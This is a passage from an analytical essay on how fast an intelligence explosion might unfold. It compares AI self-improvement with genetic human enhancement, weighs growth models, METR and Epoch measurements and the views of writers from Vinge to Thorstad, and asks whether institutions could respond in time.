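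Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy, and he noted that AI is harder to control than uranium because a heap of uranium will not try to push a control rod back out. He used the reactor to describe three scenarios. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain needs exponentially more effort, so millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve only a little more than one would. In the "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over the work of an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up without any single system getting far ahead of the others. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI rewrites its own software or acquires much more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

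Yudkowsky associated the second scenario with the economist Robin Hanson, whom he had debated on a blog in 2008, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Hanson expected many firms and machines to improve together and trade their innovations, so that no small project would overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's main reply was that human history is a poor guide, because people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers for millennia but could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

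Their disagreement matters less for reaction time than it may seem. In Yudkowsky's account, Hanson predicted that the world economy would double somewhere between every month and every year, and that the dislocation would give people "some chance to react". Even at the slowest of these rates, the economy would grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended the view that the transition would probably be gradual. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling within four years before it first completes a doubling within one year. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that is already transforming the economy. At recent growth rates, world output takes more than twenty years to double, so Christiano's slow takeoff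 would be the fastest economic change in history, and much of it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano in a series of written discussions in 2021. He doubted that weaker systems would show up in economic output at all, since regulation and habit would keep them out of most industries until a much stronger system arrived. He also pointed to human evolution, where a fairly modest change from the brains of other apes greatly expanded what the species could do. Christiano had already replied to this second point in his essay. He argued that natural selection did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so their lack of it is not evidence that small improvements can produce a sudden jump in ability. AI companies, by contrast, do try to make each system useful, and they would notice an ability that was nearly good enough.

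That reply is persuasive about the companies, but it is less relevant to whether outsiders would get a warning, which is what matters for premise 3. Even if capability rose smoothly inside a laboratory, a government that saw only the products could still perceive a jump.

### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Unlike many critics of the Singularity, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines might be intelligent in the relevant sense, and he disputes the assumptions about growth instead. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) rejects the strong hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. One of his targets is a growth curve from Bostrom's book, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

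Thorstad holds that claims of this kind start out implausible and need exceptionally strong evidence, partly because fast growth often levels off. A 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies obtained more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity with far more money and people. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Machines that replaced human researchers would still be left with the harder ideas.

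The chip figures are a particular problem for Bostrom's explosive curve. He derived it by supposing that a system had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant design effort, in line with Moore's law (the historical doubling of chip capacity about every two years) combined with advances in software. That would mean improvement gets easier as systems get better. In the 2022 working paper of the same title, Thorstad objects that the effort was nowhere near constant, so the history suggests that improvement gets harder. In the notation used here, Bostrom's curve needs *λ − β* to equal 1, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last. Thorstad's evidence counts heavily against that value but much less against 0.2. Even if improvements get harder to find, each one also adds to the research effort, so a positive *β* is compatible with an accelerating loop as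 long as *λ* is larger.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. As Thorstad says, this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

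Thorstad's last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. If intelligence works the same way, it could grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially. He invited his opponents to produce a measure that showed consistent exponential improvement, and wrote that no plausible one existed. METR's time horizon, which appeared the following year and is described below, is now a candidate, although it is debatable whether it or a chess rating measures intelligence. The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, so this argument depends a good deal on the choice of scale.

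*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent critics that Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote, distinguishes strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. That seems right for the comparison with enhanced humans. Machines would outpace institutions if they passed the point where a danger becomes irreversible before a rule was in force, and they wouldn't have to be a thousand times more intelligent than people to do that.

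In online discussion of the reply, one commenter raised a more technical weakness in the assumption that doubling effective computing power amounts to doubling the number of researchers. The commenter objected that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between people with different training. The co-author who had posted the paper argued that copies of Ava, an imagined talented engineer, could retrain and work on different problems, while a firm that hired ordinary engineers instead would soon run out of good ones. The commenter agreed that the first few Avas would help but expected a company staffed only by Avas to become a "groupthink factory".

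Diminishing returns from extra copies can turn an accelerating loop into a fading one. With *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.6, the exponent is 0.2 and the loop accelerates, as in the table. If research labour grows only with the square root of *A*, the exponent in the same research field falls to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the loop fades.

### Limits from computing power and experiments

Forethought's researchers have tried to estimate which case is more likely. Eth and Davidson found that the feedback from automated research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They also concluded that AI researchers might find ways around two obstacles, the months needed for training and the computing power needed for experiments. For example, it follows from the definition of *A* that as software becomes more efficient, a system of the same quality takes less time to train.

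*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates the size of the effect by assigning ranges to the uncertain quantities, including how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and simulating the outcome many times. It gives a probability of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years. These numbers are informed guesses. Davidson based the limits of software largely on interviews about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, and he later accepted that the uncertainty was much wider than in the simulation and that very dramatic outcomes should have more weight.

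Even a threefold compression would be hard on institutions. A fifteen-year response time would then cover developments that once took forty-five years.

Experiments may be the tighter constraint. AI researchers don't usually know in advance whether an idea will work, so they train many systems that they never release. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. A laboratory with a million automated researchers and the same number of chips would have more ideas than it could test. How much that matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with less computing power, for instance by running smaller experiments or choosing better ones. A study that tried to measure this from changes in wages and chip prices was inconclusive.

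Another possibility is that better software helps only when combined with bigger computers. Evidence suggests that much of the recent progress in algorithms works best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an improvement is useless until developers have enough training power to exploit it. In that case, capability would stall if the supply of chips stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. But they also give a less restrictive explanation of this evidence, which is that laboratories may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might have found different algorithms.

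Uneven progress could also stop the self-improvement loop. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a system, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to show that speeding up nine-tenths of a program without limit makes the whole program at most ten times faster. Progress would probably accelerate for a while, then slow until AI learned to improve the remaining part.

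*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that agents contribute to advanced research but take only the low-hanging fruit. If the robot never grows taller, the benefit is large but temporary. New models do become more capable, though, so a limit observed in one generation of AI may not apply to the next.

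### What the measurements show

The most widely quoted measure of progress is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A horizon of one hour means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It does not mean that the system works for an hour or is reliable enough for an hour-long job.

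METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%, and later analyses put the recent doubling time nearer to four months. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in May that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The best-known measure of the trend therefore cannot reliably show whether growth is accelerating beyond that point.

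Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to the end of 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. A later analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on the index sped up once and then held steady, during the period when AI began to do much of the programming in the laboratories.

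Rough estimates suggest that more than half of that climb came from larger computers, a source of progress that a software-only explosion would lack. Cunningham and colleagues derive from Epoch's data that multiplying training power by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in software efficiency adds the same. Training power has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add about 10 points a year, while a threefold yearly improvement in software would add about 7. The sum is somewhat above the observed trend, so these figures are only approximate.

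By this conversion, ten doublings of efficiency in the growth model would add about 45 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Developers took three and a half years to close that gap, helped by rapid growth in computing power. Software improvements alone would cover the same distance in just under three years in the accelerating case and ten years in the fading case.

These measures show how capable AI has become, regardless of whether humans or AI improved it. The evidence on AI improving itself comes mainly from the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from engineers copying short snippets from a chatbot to agents writing and editing whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article on that report, states that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent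 in early 2025. Code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code measure quantity, and an agent that writes long-winded programs would raise the figure without speeding up research.

Anthropic also compared its researchers' choices with its models' choices at points where a research project could go in different directions. Models released in 2025 did better than the human half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing a direction is closer to the judgement that sceptics think AI lacks. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings, and a share of the work is not necessarily an equal share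 of the progress. The company has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

Estimates based on people's impressions deserve particular caution. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers worked on projects they knew well, and AI tools were randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and are now far out of date, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but people may still overestimate the benefit.

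### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine these fragments into a test of whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI is enough to keep speeding up progress even if the companies add no people or chips. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because writers use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. Full automation wouldn't guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration, since automated researchers also face diminishing returns, and in principle the acceleration could happen without it.

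The condition is a product of three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research effort} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

The first is how fast software efficiency grows relative to research effort, which includes people, experiments and running AI agents. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets this ratio at 1. The second is almost unknown, and the paper calculates how large it would have to be. The third is the 6.5 index points already mentioned.

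Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the next doubling to come at least as soon, those 4.5 points have to double the research effort, an increase of around 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from the older model to the newer one made research 15% more productive.

The paper looks at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and accepts the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain by the end. That is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because the estimate comes from the staff themselves and because research needs more than labour. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. To meet the threshold over the whole period, productivity would have had to rise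 about ninefold.

On the best available evidence, an explosion has probably not begun, but this conclusion depends heavily on the first quantity. The estimate that software improves threefold a year comes from a 2024 study. If the true figure is tenfold, the highest published estimate, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point. The fourfold estimate would then be enough to meet the threshold, though a twofold one would not. However, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so much extra effort produced only the usual progress, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

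The effect per point also seems to be rising. According to the paper, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which did almost nothing. An average over the past year and a half therefore understates the effect of the latest point. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a short note on the paper, two of its authors write that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

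### From better software to a changed world

Fast progress inside a laboratory might still have slow effects outside it. This is the central argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can improve in months, but adoption takes longer because firms have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, and because regulators and customers demand proof of safety where mistakes are dangerous. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy in a similar way, over decades.

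Survey evidence fits this view so far. Economists surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The Epoch index rose by dozens of points over the same period.

Slow adoption might also slow improvements to the software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers need experience of real use to make a system reliable, and that they must gain it gradually where errors can kill people. Self-driving cars, for example, improved through a long series of cautious trials on public roads. The argument is stronger for driving or medicine than for AI research, where a program can often check within hours whether a change made training more efficient.

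Cunningham and colleagues formalize this difference by dividing capability into a narrow kind, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad kind, which raises economic output. Only the narrow kind has to feed back into research, so AI could accelerate in programming, mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check while improving at an ordinary pace in messier work. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in every field, but add that a narrow system might make a discovery, such as how to learn from very few examples, that turns narrow progress into broad progress.

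If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions would have decades to deal with dangers from widespread use, such as job losses. They may have less time to deal with dangers that arise inside the laboratory, because a company can use one AI system to build the next without waiting for hospitals, banks or factories to adopt either.

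## Who would understand and control a transition led by enhanced humans

Premise 2 of the human-pace argument is that people would understand a transition led by enhanced humans, because humans would both direct and undergo it. If a round of embryo enhancement takes 26 years, everyone would have plenty of time to watch the transition, but they might still not understand it. Even if they did, they might have no say in it.

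### Slow, explicable and open to influence

People who call the human path comprehensible may mean that it would be slow enough for them to notice each step, that someone could explain it and where it was heading, or that those affected could change its course. These properties often occur together, so an argument for one can look like an argument for all of them.

People may be unable to explain a change even when it happens slowly. Embryo selection is already a little like this, because a clinic can pick the highest-scoring embryo without knowing what its genes do in the brain. Suppose the chosen variants also cause a serious problem that appears only at age 40. The first enhanced children are born in year 1 and the second group in year 27. The problem appears in year 41. If institutions need fifteen years to respond, a ban takes effect in year 56, when the third group is already three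 years old. The long gap between generations helps little, because no credible warning comes until year 41. People could have banned embryo selection earlier as a precaution, but they would have had no definite evidence of harm.

A fast change, by contrast, can be fully understood and still be impossible to control. If Fermi's reactor had run on immediate neutrons alone, physicists could have predicted its growth exactly, but no operator could have reacted in time. Understanding is most useful when it comes many rounds before the danger. The physicists could use theirs only beforehand, when they could design the reactor to stay in the slow range.

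The hardest case for premise 2 is a change that only the enhanced understand, however slow it is. Most passengers can't check an airliner's design either, but they rely on inspectors who are about as capable as the designers. An inspector who can't follow a design has to trust the designer. Unenhanced people would keep some control only if the enhanced could explain the change to them, or if some of the enhanced inspected the others' work on the public's behalf.

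### Hanson, Vinge and the goldfish

A 1998 debate about Vinge's essay had as a main subject whether greater minds could explain themselves to lesser ones. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge replied to them. Two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

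Vinge described an opaque wall across the future and compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson criticized the comparison in *comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Benford, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The comparison assumes that minds fall on a single scale and that each can't understand those well above it. Hanson thought the important division was between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that can't. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract comprehension. Humans have a general language and sciences of mind that already describe many possible kinds of thinker, so Hanson saw little reason why a more capable mind couldn't explain itself to them.

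He added that humanity can exceed the limits of individuals, because groups understand things that none of their members do and run systems too complex for any one person. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Damien Sullivan gave the example of a Boeing 747, which he had heard nobody fully understands.

Hanson's argument is good but incomplete, because he doesn't say how long the explanation would take. Suppose enhanced researchers design an improvement in a month and an unenhanced agency needs three years to check it. If the next design is 26 years away, the agency finishes with 23 years to spare, but if a new design arrives every month, another 36 are waiting by the time it finishes the first. Being able to understand the designs in principle is therefore much more useful on a slow path, and premise 2 depends partly on premise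 1.

The argument is also strongest in the early rounds of enhancement. Even after a gain of 50 IQ points, the average child would only reach a level that roughly three and a half million people have today, and others already employ those people, live with them and oppose them in politics. Nobody has comparable experience with minds beyond the present human range.

Bostrom, another commentator, objected that unknowability is a very strong claim. It means that nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, in which case nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well. Bostrom thought that people could predict some things, particularly from values. Posthumans would be people's creations or people themselves, so those alive beforehand should be able to influence what posthumans want. He granted that ordinary humans might never know what a posthuman life felt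 like, but that would not rule out useful predictions about how posthumans would behave.

In the discussion that followed, Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people in a limited way. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans trying to catch it, and lice and cockroaches have done well around people. Finney concluded that people might predict simple facts about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts. This offers only modest comfort, because the foresight in premise 2 is meant to warn people of dangers they have not met before, and a butterfly's habit of avoiding large animals does not help it when a farmer ploughs up the meadow.

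In his reply, Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and made a milder claim instead, that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. It would make decisions based on an enormous amount of unconscious work, so the creature would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

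A human with enhanced intuition would be easier to imagine than a god, but not necessarily easier to supervise. People with good intuition often can't say how they reached a conclusion. An official with enhanced intuition could be willing to answer every question honestly and still be unable to give reasons that others could check.

In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Hanson (1998) wrote that it was hard to object much to the milder wording, and that the central issue was now timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years. He wanted to see the analysis behind Vinge's suggestion that this would probably happen within a few years of superhuman intelligence appearing. For enhanced humans, premise 2 remains fairly plausible after this exchange. Neither man gave a reason why the first few generations should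 be beyond explanation, and both expected understanding to become harder as minds diverged.

Pearce, writing fourteen years later specifically about biological enhancement, took a position close to Vinge's original one. He compared the coming explosion to an "event horizon" beyond which unenhanced humans could neither model nor understand the future. His main reason was that he expected edited brains to have kinds of conscious experience that natural selection never produced and that human concepts can't express. He then asked what empirical content this claim had, but didn't settle the question.

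Bostrom's distinction between feeling and behaviour partly answers the concern that enhanced humans would be hard to understand, since a mind with alien experiences might still trade, keep promises and avoid jail. But Pearce's biohackers would also edit their moods and motives. People predict each other largely by assuming that they want similar things, and each such edit would make that assumption less reliable. After many edits, the fact that humans began the process would do little to help others predict what the biohackers would do.

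### Getting used to it

A more relaxed view is that people needn't foresee much because they adapt as they go. Altman, who runs OpenAI, argues this for AI in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that the takeoff had already started and was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". In his example, people who were amazed that a computer could write a good paragraph soon wondered when it would write a good novel. Exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but he regards it as one smooth curve and expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable". He predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, some things will go badly wrong, and society will learn and adjust quickly. He also thinks some people will connect themselves to computers and that this merging will happen slowly.

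*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. People who merge with the machines can presumably adapt along with them. But Kurzweil's Singularity is also an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict technological progress. If adaptation works in his scenario, it works for those who merge, and anyone who declines would be left behind.

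Outsiders have long adapted to change with very little understanding of it. The commentator Alexander Chislenko argued in 1998 that for most people the Singularity had already arrived, because they had no useful model of how their civilisation was changing. He thought more intelligent machines and people would leave them about equally confused. He preferred to speak of a "Concept Horizon", which lies in a different place for each observer.

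However, people can get used to a change without controlling it. Altman describes a Singularity that seems slow to the people living through it. That is only one of the three properties that "comprehensible" can refer to, and it may weaken the other two. If each new ability seems routine within months, no single step looks like the one to object to. Quiroz-Gutierrez makes the related point that it would be hard to say when a gradual Singularity had arrived, because people could treat every new capability as another sign of it. Altman doesn't rely on adaptation alone. His plan in *The Gentle Singularity* is first to solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want in the long term, and only then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

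Human enhancement could similarly advance without people noticing. In the 1998 discussion, Vinge agreed that amplification might develop slowly but thought it could then become explosive. He also warned that it might emerge from research that seemed unrelated.

Scholars disagree somewhat over how much time adaptation needs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess (2016) notes that the shifts from stone to metal tools and from hunting to farming took centuries or longer, which gave people time to develop new values and habits. He expects enhancement and AI to transform society within four or five decades, or a century at most, which he calls relatively sudden. Bostrom would class the same period as a slow takeoff. He is asking whether governments could respond, while Bess is asking whether a culture could absorb the change, which may take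 several generations. Bess therefore wants societies to postpone radical self-modification and human-level AI until they have had a chance to gauge the consequences.

Finney thought that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could use them. This would cause "social shear", with some people pushing forward as fast as possible, some hanging back and others trying to hold everyone together. Hanson replied that economic growth had long worked this way, with more ideas than anyone could implement and a pace limited by society's ability to absorb change. His reply is less reassuring about enhanced people than about inventions, because inventions have no effect until somebody adopts them, while enhanced people would act on their own ideas whether or not their neighbours were ready.

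### Would enhanced humans be safer agents?

If ordinary people could not follow everything the enhanced did, they would have to rely on the enhanced behaving well. One reason to expect this is that embryo selection rearranges variants humans already carry, so the child would presumably have the usual human capacities for affection, guilt and boredom. Family and school would then have about eighteen years to give the child a language, friends and a sense of what other people will not tolerate. Nobody would have to specify human values in a programming language. Vinge made this the centre of his best case in 1993, writing that if the Singularity could be tailored, he would ask for humans to become their own successors, so that knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice.

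Existing law would also apply from the first day. An enhanced adult would be a citizen who paid taxes and could be sued. The police could arrest that person, who would have only one body and no copies in other countries.

The physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford argued that even if a small group moved beyond everyone else's view, its members would still need food and physical safety, so they would have to deal with the rest of humanity, including its envy. Vinge disagreed because he thought transcendent beings would soon have their own infrastructure. Benford seems right about the first enhanced children, who would need hospitals and supermarkets like anyone else. Vinge's reply is stronger for later generations, or for people whose abilities lie partly in machines.

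The law also protects enhanced people, however, so a slow path gives society time to correct the next round of enhancement but very little power to undo the last one. A company can withdraw a faulty program. If a round of enhancement produced dangerous people, a decent society could stop making more of them and punish those who committed crimes, but it would still have to live with the rest for seventy or eighty years, and with any children who inherited their genes.

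Human inheritance is also the main reason to worry. Vinge wrote in 1993 that "IA for individual humans creates a rather sinister elite". He was writing about amplifying individuals rather than whole groups, and chiefly meant people with better networks and interfaces, but his explanation applies just as well to people enhanced genetically. He argued that millions of years of evolution have made humans see competition as deadly, even though the losers in a modern economy can copy the winners' methods and join their firms. He thought a mind built from nothing might be much more benign than one descended from animals with fangs and talons.

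Vinge made the same point in 2010 when he called humans "naturally bloody-minded", but he was warning only about amplification that was both extreme and abrupt.

Pearce attributed men's killing of more than 100 million people in the twentieth century partly to "legacy malware", meaning inherited dispositions to compete with and harm anyone who is not a genetically identical twin. He thought that leaving human nature unchanged posed a greater threat to the future than AI turning on its makers. Both he and Vinge feared that people with ordinary human hostility would become far more capable, though neither claimed that raising intelligence makes people crueller.

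Pearce drew the opposite conclusion from Bess, that people should change more of themselves, and sooner. He considered several biological ways to make people kinder:

- Drugs that imitate the warmth of MDMA (ecstasy) without its toxicity would have to be taken for life, and he doubted that the public would accept them.
- Raising levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust, would leave the kind open to exploitation by everyone else. It can also strengthen loyalty to one's own group and, indirectly, hostility to outsiders.
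- Engineering a stronger version of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel the pain they see in others, would make deliberate cruelty practically impossible.

He named timing as the biggest problem with all of them, since wars could be fought long before any was ready.

Pearce also distinguished intelligence as IQ tests measure it from a fuller kind that includes understanding other people's points of view. Some sociopaths score well on the tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. A programme that selected only for test scores would therefore have no particular tendency to produce kind people. He argued that a truly complete intelligence would be benevolent, because representing another being's pain fully would mean feeling it. This argument makes benevolence part of the definition of complete intelligence, but doesn't show that any actual enhancement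 programme would produce such an intelligence. Even a benevolent superintelligence might not preserve ordinary humans as they are, since Pearce found it unclear why it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to remain in their present form.

### Rivals, neighbours and drifting values

Even well-meaning enhanced people could divide a society. Bess expects people to compete hard for the most powerful enhancements, because their careers and social standing would depend on them. If only the rich can afford them, the gap between rich and poor widens. Each improvement also raises the standard of normal performance, so people have to keep upgrading to stay where they are. He imagines people identifying with their enhancements and forming new social groups, with new prejudices and open conflict between them. Some people might change so much that others would no longer recognise them as clearly human.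 Vinge also foresaw acute social strains, with something like a "third world" spread through rich countries, perhaps city block by city block.

The upgrades Bess describes suit drugs and implants better than genes, because people enhanced as embryos can't easily buy the next version. If methods improve steadily, someone born in 2040 would spend a whole career competing with more capable people ten years younger. Differences between age groups are less likely to lead to violence than differences between castes, since parents generally want their children to do well. Differences between families who used enhancement and families who refused it are more worrying, especially if uptake is low, because the enhanced would then be a small minority with few relatives outside it.

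States might compete as well. Vinge imagined two countries with military programmes to create superhuman intellects. Both were convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently, and both took enormous risks in the final hours. His story assumes a hard takeoff. A race to enhance children could not be decided in hours, and rivals would have two decades to find out about the schools. They might still feel forced to start their own programmes and skip the slow safety trials.

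Selection itself could change what people care about. Value drift is a gradual movement away from present values that nobody chose. One cause is genetic correlation, which arises when some of the same variants affect two traits. In standard quantitative genetics,

$$\text{shift in the other trait} = r_g \times \text{shift in the selected trait}$$

where *r_g* is the genetic correlation and both shifts are in genetic standard deviations. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is about 10.6 points. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that higher IQ has a genetic correlation of 0.1 with being less trusting of strangers. A 5-point gain moves distrust by 0.05 standard deviations, which would leave about 52% of the enhanced children genetically more distrustful than the old average. Nobody would notice. A 50-point gain moves it by 0.47, and the figure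 rises to about 68%.

Over ten ordinary generations, people might detect the trend and correct it. Repeated selection in the laboratory would produce the whole shift in one group of children. Geneticists could prevent the shift by including the second trait in the score, but only if they had thought to measure that trait.

Parents' choices could have a similar effect. Pearce points out that prospective parents will choose genetic variants with their behavioural effects in mind, which creates a new kind of selection pressure. He asks who would want a "low-status depressive" child. Each couple might reasonably prefer a confident, competitive one, but a generation of such children could be worse at compromise than any of the parents intended.

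Adults who kept enhancing themselves could drift too. Writing about immortality, Vinge argued that a mind of fixed capacity would eventually repeat itself like a tape loop, so a mind that lived indefinitely would have to grow. He wondered what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with the person it used to be. A mind that felt little for its earlier self might feel even less for neighbours who never changed.

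Values also change without enhancement, and most people are glad that theirs differ from their ancestors'. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, gives a more direct reply in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay mainly about AI risk. Benson-Tilsen thinks that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks. He also thinks that even values depend on understanding, which often comes from unusually insightful people, so more intelligence should improve them. This may well be true of mistakes that come from confusion. Pearce's sociopaths are a counterexample to any stronger claim, because they already have the relevant facts.

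### Who gets access

Benson-Tilsen also responds to the fear of an elite. In his account, societies normally work because strong moral majorities regulate the people who deviate from them. A technology that empowers only a few can break this arrangement in two ways: a minority that already deviates might capture the technology and escape regulation, or those with access might start to deviate once they have it. If everyone has access, the majority also gets better at regulating deviators and forming moral opinions, so his conclusion explicitly depends on wide availability.

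The argument works best where it takes many people to watch and restrain others, as in policing or auditing. It is weaker where one person can do irreparable harm, because the majority then has to stop every attempt. Benson-Tilsen has a partial answer. He thinks causing a disaster takes far less understanding than producing a good outcome. Since humanity can already do great harm with the ideas it has, extra intelligence should add more to what people can build and protect than to what they can destroy. That is plausible on average, but a few exceptionally able people could still find new ways to do harm.

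Wide access would also put enhanced people in the courts, the press and the regulatory agencies, where they could check the claims of other enhanced people. Unenhanced citizens would not have to follow every argument if rival experts had good reasons to expose one another's errors, as opposing expert witnesses do at a trial. The science-fiction writer David Brin argued in the 1998 comments that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on this kind of mutual accountability, which requires open flows of information. In Brin's view, a secret enhancement programme would be dangerous even if its members were no worse than other people.

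Making enhancement widely available is harder than making it legal. A government could subsidise embryo selection, but IVF would still be unpleasant, and Pearce expects most religious and traditionally minded people to refuse enhancement for themselves and their children, so some people would stay unenhanced by choice. Delay is an even bigger obstacle. Altman's plan to distribute superintelligence could reach adults as soon as a company opened accounts for them, but embryo enhancement does nothing for anyone already born. Even if every couple used it from the first year, the voters, judges and inspectors of the next two decades would all be unenhanced, and they would have to write the first rules.

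## How long institutions take to respond to a new danger

Premise 3 of the human-pace argument is that institutions can recognise a danger and enforce a rule governing it while it can still be controlled. The dates of past government responses to new, unregulated dangers give a rough idea of how long this takes.

A full response has five stages: detection, agreement that the danger is real, rule-making, enforcement, and correction of whatever the first rule got wrong. The institutional response time, *R*, runs from the first credible warning to an enforced rule, so it covers agreement, rule-making and the start of enforcement. Slow detection does its damage earlier, by using up time before anyone gives a warning. Suppose that *N* rounds of improvement separate the first appearance of a problem from the point where it becomes irreversible, and that detecting it takes a time *D*. Institutions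 then act in time if

$$N \times T > D + R.$$

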